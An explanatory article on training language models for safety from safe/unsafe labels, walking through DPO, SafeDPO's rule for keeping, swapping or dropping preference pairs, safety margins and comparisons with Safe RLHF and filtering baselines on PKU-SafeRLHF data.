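# Training language models for safety from safe/unsafe labels, without a cost model

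## Preference pairs, safety labels and two kinds of constraint

Preference training is a late stage in building a chat model. A developer first trains a network to predict text, then fine-tunes it on example answers, and then tunes it further on people's judgements about which of two answers to a prompt is better. This makes the model more helpful but does not by itself keep it from giving harmful answers. Safety alignment research tries to make models both helpful and harmless.

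One established method, Safe RLHF, trains an extra network to score how harmful an answer is, and keeps the average score under a limit while the language model learns by trial and error. Some more recent methods don't need the extra network. They use a fixed set of answer pairs, with each answer labeled safe or unsafe, and build the labels into the loss, the quantity that training reduces. SafeDPO uses the labels to reorder or discard pairs, and BFPO turns them into a numerical target for each pair. Both build on an ordinary preference loss that has no safety term.

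*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the trouble with that ordinary loss with the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal risks. The other follows the instruction completely and is well organized. An annotator judging only helpfulness should pick the second answer, while one judging harm should pick the first. If the training data include only the helpfulness judgement, the harmful answer is recorded as the winner.

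### From preference pairs to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a winning answer y_w and a losing answer y_l. Here the winner is always the answer that annotators judged more helpful, whatever its safety. To turn such choices into something a network can learn from, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each answer has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the difference between two rewards fixes the chance that one answer beats the other:

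P(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the better answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. These chances depend only on the difference in rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them. The whole derivation relies on this property.

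Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the model in two steps. Developers first fit a reward network to the annotators' choices, and then train the language model to earn high reward without straying far from where it began. Write π_θ(y | x) for the probability that the model in training gives answer y, and π_ref(y | x) for the probability under the reference model, normally the model as it stood before preference training. The objective is to maximise

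E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over the model's own answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π_θ / π_ref) over those answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The coefficient β sets how strongly the reference model pulls.

This objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, define

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

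where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective and collecting terms gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_opt). Training cannot affect the first term. The second is at its best, zero, exactly when π_θ equals π_opt. So the ideal model takes each reference probability, multiplies it by e^(r/β) and rescales. With β = 1, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by about 2.7; with β = 0.1, the same point multiplies them by about 22,000.

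In practice nobody can compute Z(x), because it sums over every possible answer. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets round this by running the solution backwards. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the steps. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

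The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the annotators' choices that contains the language model and the reference model and no reward network at all. Define the log-ratio gap

m = log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)).

This is how much more the trained model favours the winner over the loser than the reference model does, in log probability. The DPO loss for one pair is then

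L = −log σ(β m),

and training minimises its average over the data. When training starts from the reference model, m is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The slope of the loss with respect to m is −β · σ(−β m). Each pair therefore pushes its own gap upwards, hardest when the model still has the order wrong and ever more weakly as the gap widens.

In the serial-killer pair, the winner is the harmful answer, so the loss goes down only as the model shifts probability towards that answer relative to the refusal. The formula has no term for safety, so it treats a pair with a dangerous winner the same way as a pair about cooking.

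*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that DPO on helpfulness preferences made a 7-billion-parameter model's answers less safe. The share of test answers rated safe fell from 45.5% to 37.6% when a separate harm-scoring network judged them, and from 53.0% to 43.4% when GPT-4 did.

Training on the safer answer of each pair instead improves safety but adds little helpfulness. In the same experiments, it raised the share of answers that the harm-scoring network judged safe to 75.7%. But the resulting model scored only 0.52 on a helpfulness scale where the starting model scored 0 and the helpfulness-trained model scored 10. Neither set of preferences is enough alone, which is why a second kind of annotation is used.

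### What a safety label records

A safety label h marks one answer to one prompt as unsafe (h = 1) or safe (h = 0). It does not compare answers or grade how unsafe they are. Much of the work on label-based training uses data from a group at Peking University. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest version, which has 44,600 prompts, about 265,000 labelled answers and 166,800 preference pairs. Llama models wrote the answers, and language models wrote more than three quarters of the prompts, most of them designed to invite harmful answers. Of the answers, 54% are labelled safe and 46% unsafe.

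GPT-4 proposed a label, with reasoning, for each answer, and 28 full-time annotators then made their own judgement. An answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 19 categories of harm, which range from insults and copyright infringement to cybercrime and threats to national security. The label applies to the answer as a reply to its prompt, so a refusal of a request for help with murder is safe.

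The same dataset has two other kinds of safety annotation, which are easy to confuse with the label. The first is a severity grade for unsafe answers. "Minor" covers slight discomfort or limited harm within the law, "moderate" covers damage that calls for the authorities or professionals, and "severe" covers harm to whole groups of people. Moderate harm makes up 72.5% of the unsafe answers, with minor and severe at roughly 14% each. The second is a comparison, in which annotators mark the safer of two answers. In one published example, a user asks how to break into a government database. Both answers explain how, and both are labelled "unsafe" and graded "severe", but the annotators still marked one as safer, a difference that a method using only the labels cannot detect.

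A harm score is the output c(x, y) of a cost model, a network trained on the annotations, rather than a number that a person assigns. Dai and colleagues fit their cost model to the comparisons and the labels together. The comparisons train the network to give the more harmful answer of a pair the higher score, and the labels set the zero point, so that unsafe answers score positive and safe ones negative. Kim and colleagues write the label as a function of the score, h = 1 if c(x, y) > 0, which is convenient for proofs. In the data, however, people supply the labels first, and the network then learns a scale that fits them. Ji and colleagues checked such a scale against human safety ratings and found that its zero point fell about where people drew the line between safe and unsafe.

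All of these annotations contain some errors. Agreement between the groups that worked on or checked the data ranged from 82.3% (crowdworkers and GPT-4) to 88.2% (the project manager and the researchers), so another checker would have changed roughly one annotation in eight to one in six. A cost model can smooth over a stray label because it fits one function to many examples. Errors matter more for a method that reverses a pair because of its labels, since it takes each label as given.

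Combining the two safety labels of a pair with the helpfulness judgement gives four classes:

- both answers are safe;
- the winner is safe and the loser unsafe;
- the winner is unsafe and the loser safe, as in the serial-killer example (an unsafe-winner pair);
- both answers are unsafe.

The two middle classes together are the mixed pairs. The overall shares of safe and unsafe answers do not determine how many pairs fall into each class. If the labels within a pair were independent, about 50% of pairs would be mixed, 29% would have two safe answers and 21% would have two unsafe ones. But the answers in a pair share a prompt, which should make their labels agree more often. Ji and colleagues also deliberately paired dissimilar answers, which may make the labels agree less often. The estimate is therefore rough, and it does not show how many mixed pairs have a safe winner and how many have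 an unsafe one.

Unsafe winners may be less common than the opening example suggests. Kim and colleagues discuss a prompt from a frustrated pet owner who wants to abuse the animal without anyone noticing. One answer gives advice on doing so, while the other declines and suggests ways to calm down. The first is more helpful in the literal sense, but they report that in the PKU data answers like the second often count as both safe and more helpful. Ji and colleagues give a similar example, in which one model explained how to bribe an official without leaving evidence and another recommended a lawyer. Annotators preferred the second answer for both safety and helpfulness. The written guidelines treat safety as separate from helpfulness and rank answers by accuracy, information and obedience to the instruction, but annotators seem to have found safety and helpfulness hard to keep apart. Still,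 helpfulness training on the smaller PKU-SafeRLHF-30K set, with about 27,000 training pairs, made Kim and colleagues' model less safe, so the data must contain enough pairs that push a model toward harmful answers.

### Two ways to state the safety requirement

"The model should be safe" can mean two different things once it has to become a formula. The stricter version is a hard constraint. It asks for the most helpful model, still with the pull towards the reference model, subject to

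c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every answer y that the model can give.

In terms of labels, π_θ(y | x) = 0 whenever h = 1: no unsafe answer has any probability at all. The looser version is an average-cost constraint,

E[c(x, y)] ≤ b,

where the expectation again runs over prompts and the model's own answers, and b is a limit that the developer chooses.

Dai and colleagues state the hard constraint as their goal but train under the average one, because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee that every possible answer is safe. Kim and colleagues object that the average constraint is too weak, since even rare violations carry serious risk in some settings. They are right about the formula, because very safe answers can offset dangerous ones in an average. A model can therefore meet the limit while a fixed share of its answers stays harmful.

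The hard constraint also has a drawback, since it depends only on the sign of the harm score and therefore treats a petty insult the same as instructions for attacking a power grid. Because only the sign matters, a yes-or-no label is enough to state the constraint. An average-cost constraint requires a measure of how bad each answer is, which the label does not contain.

A pipeline like Safe RLHF uses a reward model, a cost model and two more networks that estimate expected reward and cost during reinforcement learning. The label-based methods remove all four, leaving only the model in training and the reference model. They also do not generate new answers during training or need annotators to say which of two answers is safer.

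### Four answers to one prompt

*Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced BFPO, gives a small example that illustrates these definitions and makes the losses in later sections easier to compare. It has four possible answers, y1 to y4, in falling order of helpfulness. Answers y1 and y3 are safe; y2 and y4 are unsafe. The paper codes a safe answer as 1, so its labels are reversed here. The reference model gives each answer a probability of 1/4.

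The four answers make six pairs, which cover every class. Both answers are safe in y1–y3, and both are unsafe in y2–y4. The other four pairs each have one safe and one unsafe answer. The safe answer wins in y1–y2, y1–y4 and y3–y4, and the unsafe answer wins in y2–y3, where annotators found it more helpful. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary DPO on all six pairs, with the more helpful answer as the winner each time. The model's final probabilities followed the order of helpfulness, so the unsafe y2 was more probable than the safe y3.

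Zhang and colleagues specify only the order of the answers. To get probabilities, suppose the rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1. The formula for π_opt then gives the best model for helpfulness alone. Removing the unsafe answers and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 gives the best model under the hard constraint.

| Answer | Label | Reward | Reference model | Best for helpfulness alone | Best under the hard constraint |
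|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | safe (h = 0) | 3 | 0.25 | 0.644 | 0.881 |
| y2 | unsafe (h = 1) | 2 | 0.25 | 0.237 | 0 |
| y3 | safe (h = 0) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.087 | 0.119 |
| y4 | unsafe (h = 1) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.032 | 0 |

Even without a constraint, the total probability of an unsafe answer falls from 50% to 27%, but only because the most helpful answer happens to be safe. The reference model gives y2 and y3 equal probability, while the model trained for helpfulness makes the unsafe one 2.7 times as likely as the safe one.

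An average-cost constraint might not change the helpfulness-only model. If both safe answers have a harm score of −2, y2 has a score of +2 and y4 has a score of +1, the model's expected score is about −0.96. This is well below a limit of zero, so the model already satisfies the constraint, even though more than a quarter of its answers are unsafe.

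## Reordering pairs so that the safe response wins

SafeDPO aims to satisfy the hard constraint, which gives every unsafe answer zero probability. Kim and colleagues at LG AI Research released a preprint in May 2025 and published a revised version at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Before training, their method uses the safety labels to decide which preference pairs to leave unchanged, reverse or discard. It then runs DPO on the remaining pairs, with an optional safety margin in the loss. Leaving pairs unchanged and reversing them both follow strictly from the hard constraint, but discarding them does not, and the two versions of the paper differ on that step.

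### From an infinite penalty to a sorting rule

Instead of imposing the hard constraint on every possible answer separately, Kim and colleagues fold it into the reward. They define

r_c(x, y) = r(x, y) if y is safe, and r_c(x, y) = −∞ if y is unsafe,

and maximise this reward with the usual pull towards the reference model and no constraint. A model that gives an unsafe answer any probability at all now has an expected reward of minus infinity, so the best model gives such answers none.

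The remaining steps are the same as in DPO, and the exact solution is the earlier formula for π_opt with r_c in place of r. For an unsafe answer, the factor e^(r_c/β) is zero, so the answer has zero probability and the normalizing sum Z(x) includes only safe answers. The formula is undefined if the reference model has no safe answer to a prompt, since Z(x) would then be zero. Kim and colleagues assume that this never happens, because a refusal is always possible.

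The method is meant to rank safe, helpful answers above bare refusals. A conference poster by Kim and colleagues gives the example of a user who feels upset and might do something bad. A response that encourages the user to act on the feeling should get zero probability. "I can't help with that" is allowed but ranks low. An answer that won't support harm but offers help with coping ranks highest.

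Solving the formula for r_c and putting the result into the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss again, −log σ(β m). The only change is in who wins. The loss needs pairs whose winners r_c would favour, and annotators chose their winners by helpfulness. So the existing pairs need converting, and the difference between the two r_c values in the Bradley-Terry formula shows how:

- If both answers are safe, the difference is the same as before, and the annotators' choice stands.
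- If one answer is safe and the other unsafe, the safe answer leads by infinity. Since σ(∞) = 1, it wins with certainty, even where annotators found the unsafe answer more helpful.
- If both answers are unsafe, the difference is −∞ minus −∞, which has no value.

The ICLR version turns this into a rule that keeps a pair if its winner is safe, swaps the winner and loser if only the loser is safe, and drops the pair if both are unsafe. Applying the rule takes one pass over the data and needs only the two labels and the recorded winner.

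In a mixed pair, the safety labels alone decide the winner, so the helpfulness judgement no longer has any influence. Helpfulness judgements matter only when both answers are safe, which is about 29% of pairs on the rough estimate given earlier.

*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which derives a wider family of such losses, explains why putting a large penalty in the loss works badly as a substitute for reordering the data. The method subtracts a fixed penalty C from the reward of every unsafe answer. When C is large, a factor in the loss that depends exponentially on C explodes or vanishes, and training becomes unstable. The paper therefore sorts the data by the same keep, swap and drop rule and uses only a moderate C.

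The argument for the swap is that any penalty C larger than the helpfulness gap reverses the order of the pair. This is true, but in the swapped data the safe answer wins every time, which would require an infinite penalty. Suppose an unsafe answer leads a safe one by one point of reward. With a penalty of 3, the safe answer leads by 2 points and wins 88% of comparisons. With a penalty of 10, it wins 99.99%.

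### The rule applied to four answers

In the four-answer example, y1 and y3 are safe, y2 and y4 are unsafe, and helpfulness falls from y1 to y4. The rule treats the six pairs as follows.

| Pair | More helpful answer | Labels | Treatment | Winner in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1–y2 | y1 | safe, unsafe | keep | y1 |
| y1–y3 | y1 | both safe | keep | y1 |
| y1–y4 | y1 | safe, unsafe | keep | y1 |
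| y2–y3 | y2 | unsafe, safe | swap | y3 |
| y2–y4 | y2 | both unsafe | drop | none |
| y3–y4 | y3 | safe, unsafe | keep | y3 |

Five pairs remain, only one of them reversed, and they are enough to recover the best model under the hard constraint. With the earlier rewards (3, 2, 1 and 0, and β = 1), y1 leads y3 by two points, so annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model choose y1 in 88% of comparisons. Averaged over many comparisons, the loss is lowest when the model's odds of y1 over y3 match the annotators', at about 7.4 to 1. That gives y1 a probability of 0.881 and y3 0.119, as in the constrained column of the earlier table.

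The other four pairs each compare a safe answer with an unsafe one, and the safe answer always wins. For these pairs the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the gap m grows, so training keeps pushing the probabilities of y2 and y4 towards zero. Dropping the y2–y4 pair does no harm here, because both answers already lose to y1 and y3 in these four pairs.

### Checking the equivalence

Kim and colleagues claim in Proposition 4.3 that, for any setting of the model's parameters, the loss on the sorted pairs equals the loss on pairs whose winners follow r_c. If that holds, sorting is an exact substitute for annotations that nobody could collect. Their proof covers each class of pair in turn.

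When both answers are safe, the rewards are unchanged, the rule leaves the pair as it was, and the two losses are equal.

Mixed pairs also pass, as the example shows. Annotators prefer y2 to y3 about 73% of the time, and the rule swaps those pairs. It keeps the other 27%, where they prefer y3. The winner is therefore always y3, as r_c requires, however inconsistent the annotators are about helpfulness in these pairs.

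The proposition assumes that the safety labels are correct. If both answers in a pair are unsafe but one is mislabelled "safe", the rule treats the pair as mixed, makes the mislabelled answer the certain winner, and so trains the model towards a harmful answer. If both answers are safe but the winner is mislabelled "unsafe", the rule reverses a good helpfulness judgement.

The remaining case is a pair of two unsafe answers, where the proof has to evaluate −∞ minus −∞. Kim and colleagues argue that unsafe answers have zero weight under r_c, so such pairs lie "outside the support" of the intended data and dropping them changes nothing. This doesn't follow, because a reward determines only which answer wins a pair and has no effect on which pairs exist. In their set-up the answers come from the reference model, and more than half of their starting model's test answers counted as unsafe. Zero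 weight also can't justify excluding a pair, because every mixed pair contains an answer with zero weight, and the whole method relies on mixed pairs.

The proposition is true if the intended loss is defined to leave out pairs in which both answers are unsafe. That is a sensible convention, but the hard constraint doesn't require it.

The preprint uses the opposite convention. Kim and colleagues swap a pair only when the winner is unsafe and the loser is safe, so pairs with two unsafe answers keep their original order. In their proof, they treat all pairs with matching labels as one case and state that the difference in reward is the same under r_c as under r. But for two unsafe answers, the difference is finite under r and undefined under r_c.

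The preprint's claim becomes meaningful if unsafe answers receive a finite penalty C. Subtracting C from the rewards of two unsafe answers leaves the difference between them unchanged, so the more helpful one still ranks higher by the same margin. This holds however large C is, so letting C grow without limit supports keeping the pair. Both versions of the paper present their rule as exact, and both rules lead to the same ideal model, because the hard constraint gives every unsafe answer zero probability regardless of how the unsafe answers are ranked.

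The choice can still matter during training. A pair such as y2–y4, kept in its original order, pushes the model towards the more helpful of two harmful answers. Nguyen and colleagues drop these pairs because a safe model gives both answers almost no probability, so in their view ranking them adds "no useful gradient signal". How hard a pair pushes depends on the gap m and not on how probable its answers are, so at the start of training a pair of unsafe answers still pushes as hard as any other, though not towards safety.

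Some of Kim and colleagues' own results suggest that training on pairs with two unsafe answers does harm. In an appendix, they add the safety margin to ordinary DPO on helpfulness preferences, without swapping or dropping any pairs. When the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, the margin works in reverse and weakens the push towards the unsafe answer. At a margin of 10, the initial push is about 11,000 times weaker than normal, so these pairs have almost no effect. The resulting model had a harmless ratio of 51.63%, compared with 62.13% for a model trained with the same margin on only the pairs with safe winners. The main remaining difference between the two training sets is that only the first includes pairs with two unsafe answers. A ten-point gap in a single comparison is modest evidence for the ICLR rule.

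Dropping pairs with two unsafe answers also has a drawback, because a prompt with no other pairs disappears from training. By the earlier rough estimate, about a fifth of all pairs have two unsafe answers. Models probably tend to answer the lost prompts harmfully, and the trained model has to handle them using what it learned from other prompts. A developer could write a refusal for each lost prompt and pair it with one of the unsafe answers. Kim and colleagues defend their assumption about safe answers by pointing out that a refusal can always be included, but their rule only sorts existing answers and doesn't add any.

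### Swapping compared with filtering

The obvious remedy for pairs that teach a model to prefer harmful answers is to delete them. Kim and colleagues tested this with a baseline they call DPO-SafeBetter, which removes every pair whose winner is unsafe, whether the loser is safe or unsafe. Under the ICLR rule, SafeDPO keeps the same pairs as DPO-SafeBetter and adds the pairs with an unsafe winner and a safe loser in reversed form, so these swapped pairs are the only difference between the two training sets.

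They make a large difference. With a margin of 10 in both methods, a harm-scoring network judged 62.13% of responses harmless for DPO-SafeBetter and 97.24% for SafeDPO. Both methods started from a model that scored about 45%. This comparison is in the paper's appendix. The main comparison uses the margin only for SafeDPO, and the gap is wider, at 49.75% against 96.87%.

In the main comparison, SafeDPO's advantage over DPO-SafeBetter is nearly one-sided. Of 798 test prompts, 377 got a safe answer from SafeDPO and an unsafe one from DPO-SafeBetter, while the reverse happened for one. Both models gave unsafe answers to 24 prompts.

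The filtered model is also a real example of the weakness of an average-cost constraint. At a margin of 10, its average harm score was −1.39, on the safe side of zero, but almost 38% of its answers were unsafe.

The first step of training in the four-answer example shows how reversing a pair differs from deleting it. Every gap m is zero then, so all pairs push equally hard, each raising the log probability of its winner and lowering that of its loser. The net push on an answer is therefore its wins minus its losses.

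| Answer | DPO on all six pairs | Filtering | SafeDPO, preprint rule | SafeDPO, ICLR rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 (safe) | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| y2 (unsafe) | +1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| y3 (safe) | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| y4 (unsafe) | −3 | −2 | −3 | −2 |

Ordinary DPO pushes the unsafe y2 up and the safe y3 down. Filtering stops this, but it leaves no pair that compares y2 and y3 directly, and y3 gets no net push. Swapping adds that comparison, which pushes y3 up and y2 further down.

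The example understates the problem with filtering, because a real model has to generalise from the pairs it sees to new prompts. After filtering, the winner of every remaining pair is both safe and the more helpful answer, so a model that had learned only to be helpful would get every pair right. Little in these pairs teaches the model to give up helpfulness for safety. In a swapped pair, the less helpful answer wins only because of the safety labels.

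The helpfulness scores fit this account. In the main comparison, DPO-SafeBetter scored 9.08 and the helpfulness-trained model scored 10, so filtering produced a model close to an ordinary helpfulness-trained one.

The prompts behind the swapped pairs probably matter too. An unsafe answer wins on helpfulness when it carries out a harmful request better than the safe alternative does, as in the serial-killer example. Filtering deletes these pairs, in which harmful answers compete most strongly with safe ones. In the preprint, Kim and colleagues say they built the baseline because they suspected that many such pairs were making helpfulness-trained models unsafe. They conclude from the result that training has to actively penalise unsafe answers.

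Results from DPO-Harmless, Kim and colleagues' model trained on safety comparisons, give further support. In nearly every mixed pair, the winner in its training data should be the safe answer, so it is trained to prefer the same answer as SafeDPO in the pairs that SafeDPO swaps. With a margin of 10, it reached a harmless ratio of 93.88%, much closer to SafeDPO's ratio than to the filtered model's. Its helpfulness score was 3.43, against 4.86 for SafeDPO, which still learns from helpfulness judgements between safe answers.

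With unlimited data and training, filtering would produce the same model as swapping. Suppose that a great many annotators judged the y2–y3 pair. About 27% of them would choose y3, and deleting the other verdicts would leave only comparisons that y3 wins. The loss would then push the probability of y2 towards zero, as it does after swapping. But each entry in the real data records a single winner, so deleting an unsafe-winner pair usually deletes the only comparison between those two answers. The 35-point gap comes from limited data and limited training, and its size could change with a different data set.

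There is also some doubt about which pairs SafeDPO trained on. The preprint and the ICLR version report identical figures for these experiments, including the 97.24%, although the rule changed between the two versions. If the runs followed the preprint's rule, SafeDPO also trained on pairs with two unsafe answers, so the swapped pairs were not its only difference from DPO-SafeBetter. This probably wouldn't weaken the case for swapping, because the extra pairs seem to make a model less safe, and SafeDPO might have done slightly better without them.

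The swapped pairs lower the helpfulness score. At a margin of 10, the filtered model (DPO-SafeBetter) scored 8.82 and SafeDPO scored 4.86. Part of that loss is intended, since many test prompts invite harm and a complete answer to a harmful request can count as helpful. Kim and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 compare the two methods' answers where both were safe. It rated SafeDPO's answer more helpful in 69% of these cases and DPO-SafeBetter's in 30%, so the lower score doesn't seem to reflect less helpful safe answers, at least by GPT-5.1's judgment.

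### A different method called Safe-DPO

*Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety* (Alami, Almansoori and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same name, Safe-DPO, for a different method, the plain DPO loss on safety data. The team, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, trained the institute's Falcon 11B model with a range of existing preference losses and added "Safe-" to each loss's name. They used 47,077 pairs filtered from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with a safe answer and a less safe one.

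The safer answer is already the winner in every pair, so no pair needs reordering. The loss has no safety margin, and the training data do not rank answers by helpfulness, so the model cannot learn from them which of two safe answers is better. The method's design is much closer to DPO-Harmless than to SafeDPO.

Safe-DPO raised the share of safe answers on ALERT, a benchmark of prompts in six categories of risk, from 64.42% to 99.30%, as classified by Llama Guard 3 8B. It cut the success rate of attacks from 45.60% to 1.04% on a second set of prompts, which use tricks such as misleading prefixes and jailbreaks to draw out harmful answers. But Alami and colleagues report that safety training reduced the model's general abilities, particularly in mathematics.

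The 99.30% isn't comparable to SafeDPO's 97.24%, because the models, prompts and judges all differ. The result does show that plain DPO can make a model's answers much safer when the safer answer wins every pair. The Falcon experiments don't test whether sorting by labels can do this while preserving a preference for helpful answers.

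## The margin between safe and unsafe responses

Once SafeDPO has sorted the pairs, the safe answer wins every mixed pair, and training widens the gap between it and the unsafe answer. The push weakens as the gap grows. Kim and colleagues expected this to suppress unsafe answers only gradually, so they added a safety margin Δ to the loss:

L = −log σ(βm − (h_l − h_w)Δ), with Δ ≥ 0.

Here h_w and h_l are the safety labels of the winner and the loser after sorting. If both answers are safe, the margin term is zero and the loss is the ordinary DPO loss. In a mixed pair h_l − h_w = 1, so the loss becomes

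L = −log σ(βm − Δ).

With the margin, the log-ratio gap must be larger by Δ/β to reach the same loss. Kim and colleagues used β = 0.1 and Δ = 10 in their main experiments, so the gap must be larger by 100.

A gap of 100 means that the odds of the safe answer over the unsafe one are e^100 (about 10^43) times as high as in the reference model. Fairly modest changes to each token's probability can produce a gap this large, because the log probability of an answer is a sum over all its tokens (words or pieces of words). If the unsafe answer has 100 tokens, dividing each token's probability by about 2.7 produces a gap of 100 even if the safe answer's probability doesn't change.

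### How the margin changes training

The slope of the loss on a mixed pair with respect to m is −β · σ(Δ − βm). The factor σ(Δ − βm) works as a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how hard the pair pushes. With β = 0.1 it takes these values:

| Gap m | Δ = 0 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 5 | Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.993 | 0.99995 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.9997 |
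| 50 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.993 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.0003 | 0.007 | 0.50 |

At the start of training, even the largest margin can only double a mixed pair's gradient weight, from 0.50 to just under 1. The margin has a larger effect later. Without one, the weight is close to zero by the time the pair's gap m reaches 50. With Δ = 10, the weight is still close to 1 at that gap and falls to one half only at m = 100.

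If each update widened a pair's gap in proportion to the pair's weight, reaching a gap of 50 would take about 30 times as many updates without a margin as with Δ = 10. In a real network, the ratio will differ because the pairs share parameters and affect one another.

The margin also shifts the balance from helpfulness toward safety. SafeDPO uses the helpfulness judgement only in pairs with two safe answers, which have no margin and start with a weight of 0.50. A mixed pair with Δ = 10 starts with twice that weight. If both kinds of pair reach a gap of 20, the mixed pair has about eight times the weight of the other.

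### Why the margin leaves the optimum unchanged

In Proposition 4.4 of the SafeDPO paper, Kim and colleagues claim that the loss has the same optimal solutions for every Δ ≥ 0. They prove this by considering each class of pair. The margin term is zero when both answers are safe, and sorting has already removed the pairs with two unsafe answers. In a mixed pair, the optimal model gives the unsafe answer zero probability, so increasing Δ does not change the optimal solution.

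On a mixed pair, the loss has no minimum, as in the four-answer example. It approaches its limit only as the gap goes to infinity and the unsafe answer's probability goes to zero. Adding a margin shifts the curve right by Δ/β, and the loss still has no minimum.

So the margin can make a difference only because training stops early, at a finite gap. Kim and colleagues stopped after three passes over the data. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) argue in *Suan*, which proposes a rival method, that preference training rarely converges in practice, and that the form of the gradient therefore matters more than the solution it would eventually reach. If they are right, the proposition offers reassurance about the goal of training, but little about the model it produces.

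The result also depends on correct labels. Suppose that 10% of the mixed pairs of some kind have their labels swapped, and that the model can't tell these pairs from the others. The mislabelled pairs counteract the correct ones, so the combined loss is now lowest at a finite gap. This minimum is at βm = 2.2 without a margin and at βm = 12.1 with Δ = 10. With β = 0.1, the margin raises the optimal gap from 22 to 121. The model then follows the majority of the labels much more strongly, which helps if the majority is right.

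SafeDPO's guarantees don't carry over to every preference loss. Kim and colleagues suggest applying the same recipe to other losses and say the resulting methods inherit the guarantees, but one of their examples, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), is an exception. IPO uses a squared loss, (m − 1/(2κ))², in which the constant κ sets a target for the gap. Cherednichenko and Klypa explain that the target is meant to keep the gap from growing without bound. The loss is lowest at the target, so adding a margin would move the optimum, but the unsafe answer would still have some probability there. Proposition 4.4 holds for SafeDPO because the logistic loss has no such target.

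### How large a margin to use

Kim and colleagues trained SafeDPO with margins of 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20. They report that the harmless ratio was high at every margin, including 0, and conclude that sorting the pairs is enough to suppress most unsafe answers.

The margin seems to have made SafeDPO safer. Kim and colleagues describe SafeDPO without a margin as comparable to Safe RLHF in both safety and helpfulness. In their main comparison, Safe RLHF had a harmless ratio of 88.97%, and SafeDPO with a margin of 10 had 96.87%. If "comparable" means within a point or two, the margin cut unsafe answers from about one in nine to about one in thirty.

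A margin of 50 was too large and made the model less helpful. Kim and colleagues recommend values between 0 and 10. They explain that a very large margin keeps the weight close to 1, so training continues to lower the probability of unsafe answers at full strength. They add that earlier work linked such updates to degenerate text.

With a margin of Δ = 10, the weight already starts at 0.99995, so a margin of 50 can't make the initial push noticeably stronger. It can only keep the push strong at gaps where it would have begun to fade with a margin of 10. With β = 0.1, the weight at Δ = 10 is still 0.95 at a gap of 70. If the gaps had all stayed below that level, the two settings would have trained almost identical models. The loss of helpfulness at Δ = 50 therefore suggests that many mixed pairs reached gaps of 70 or more, unless the loss was due to chance.

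### Adding the margin to plain DPO

Kim and colleagues tested whether the margin alone could make a model safe, which would make sorting the pairs unnecessary. They added the same margin term to three versions of DPO: DPO-Helpful, which is ordinary DPO on helpfulness preferences, the filtered DPO-SafeBetter, and the safety-trained DPO-Harmless. Each cell gives the harmless ratio, as measured by the harm-scoring network, followed by the helpfulness score.

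| Method | Δ = 0 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 5 | Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-Helpful | 38.6%; 10.00 | 43.75%; 9.98 | 49.5%; 9.60 | 51.63%; 9.18 |
| DPO-SafeBetter | 50.5%; 9.04 | 56%; 8.84 | 60.5%; 8.90 | 62.13%; 8.82 |
| DPO-Harmless | 76.82%; 1.04 | 86.25%; 1.62 | 90.13%; 3.11 | 93.88%; 3.43 |

SafeDPO with a margin of 10 reached 97.24%, with a helpfulness score of 4.86. Kim and colleagues call the gains from the margin modest and conclude that the sorting step is the key factor.

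The first two rows support them. DPO-Helpful and DPO-SafeBetter gained 12 or 13 points and still gave unsafe answers to more than a third of the prompts.

The third row doesn't fit as well. DPO-Harmless's share of unsafe answers fell 17 points, from 23% to 6%, which closed more than four fifths of the distance to SafeDPO. This is probably because the safe answer already wins nearly all of its mixed pairs, so the margin strengthens the preference for the safe answer without any swap. In DPO-Helpful the unsafe answer still wins some of the mixed pairs, and in DPO-SafeBetter those pairs are missing.

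The margin works well once the safe answer is preferred in every pair that has one safe and one unsafe answer, however the developer achieves this. With safety comparisons for every pair, a developer could get most of SafeDPO's safety by adding a margin to plain DPO.

SafeDPO keeps its advantage in helpfulness. Its average helpfulness score had a standard error of 0.11 across three random seeds, so random variation in SafeDPO's training is unlikely to explain the gap. Kim and colleagues don't report a spread for DPO-Harmless.

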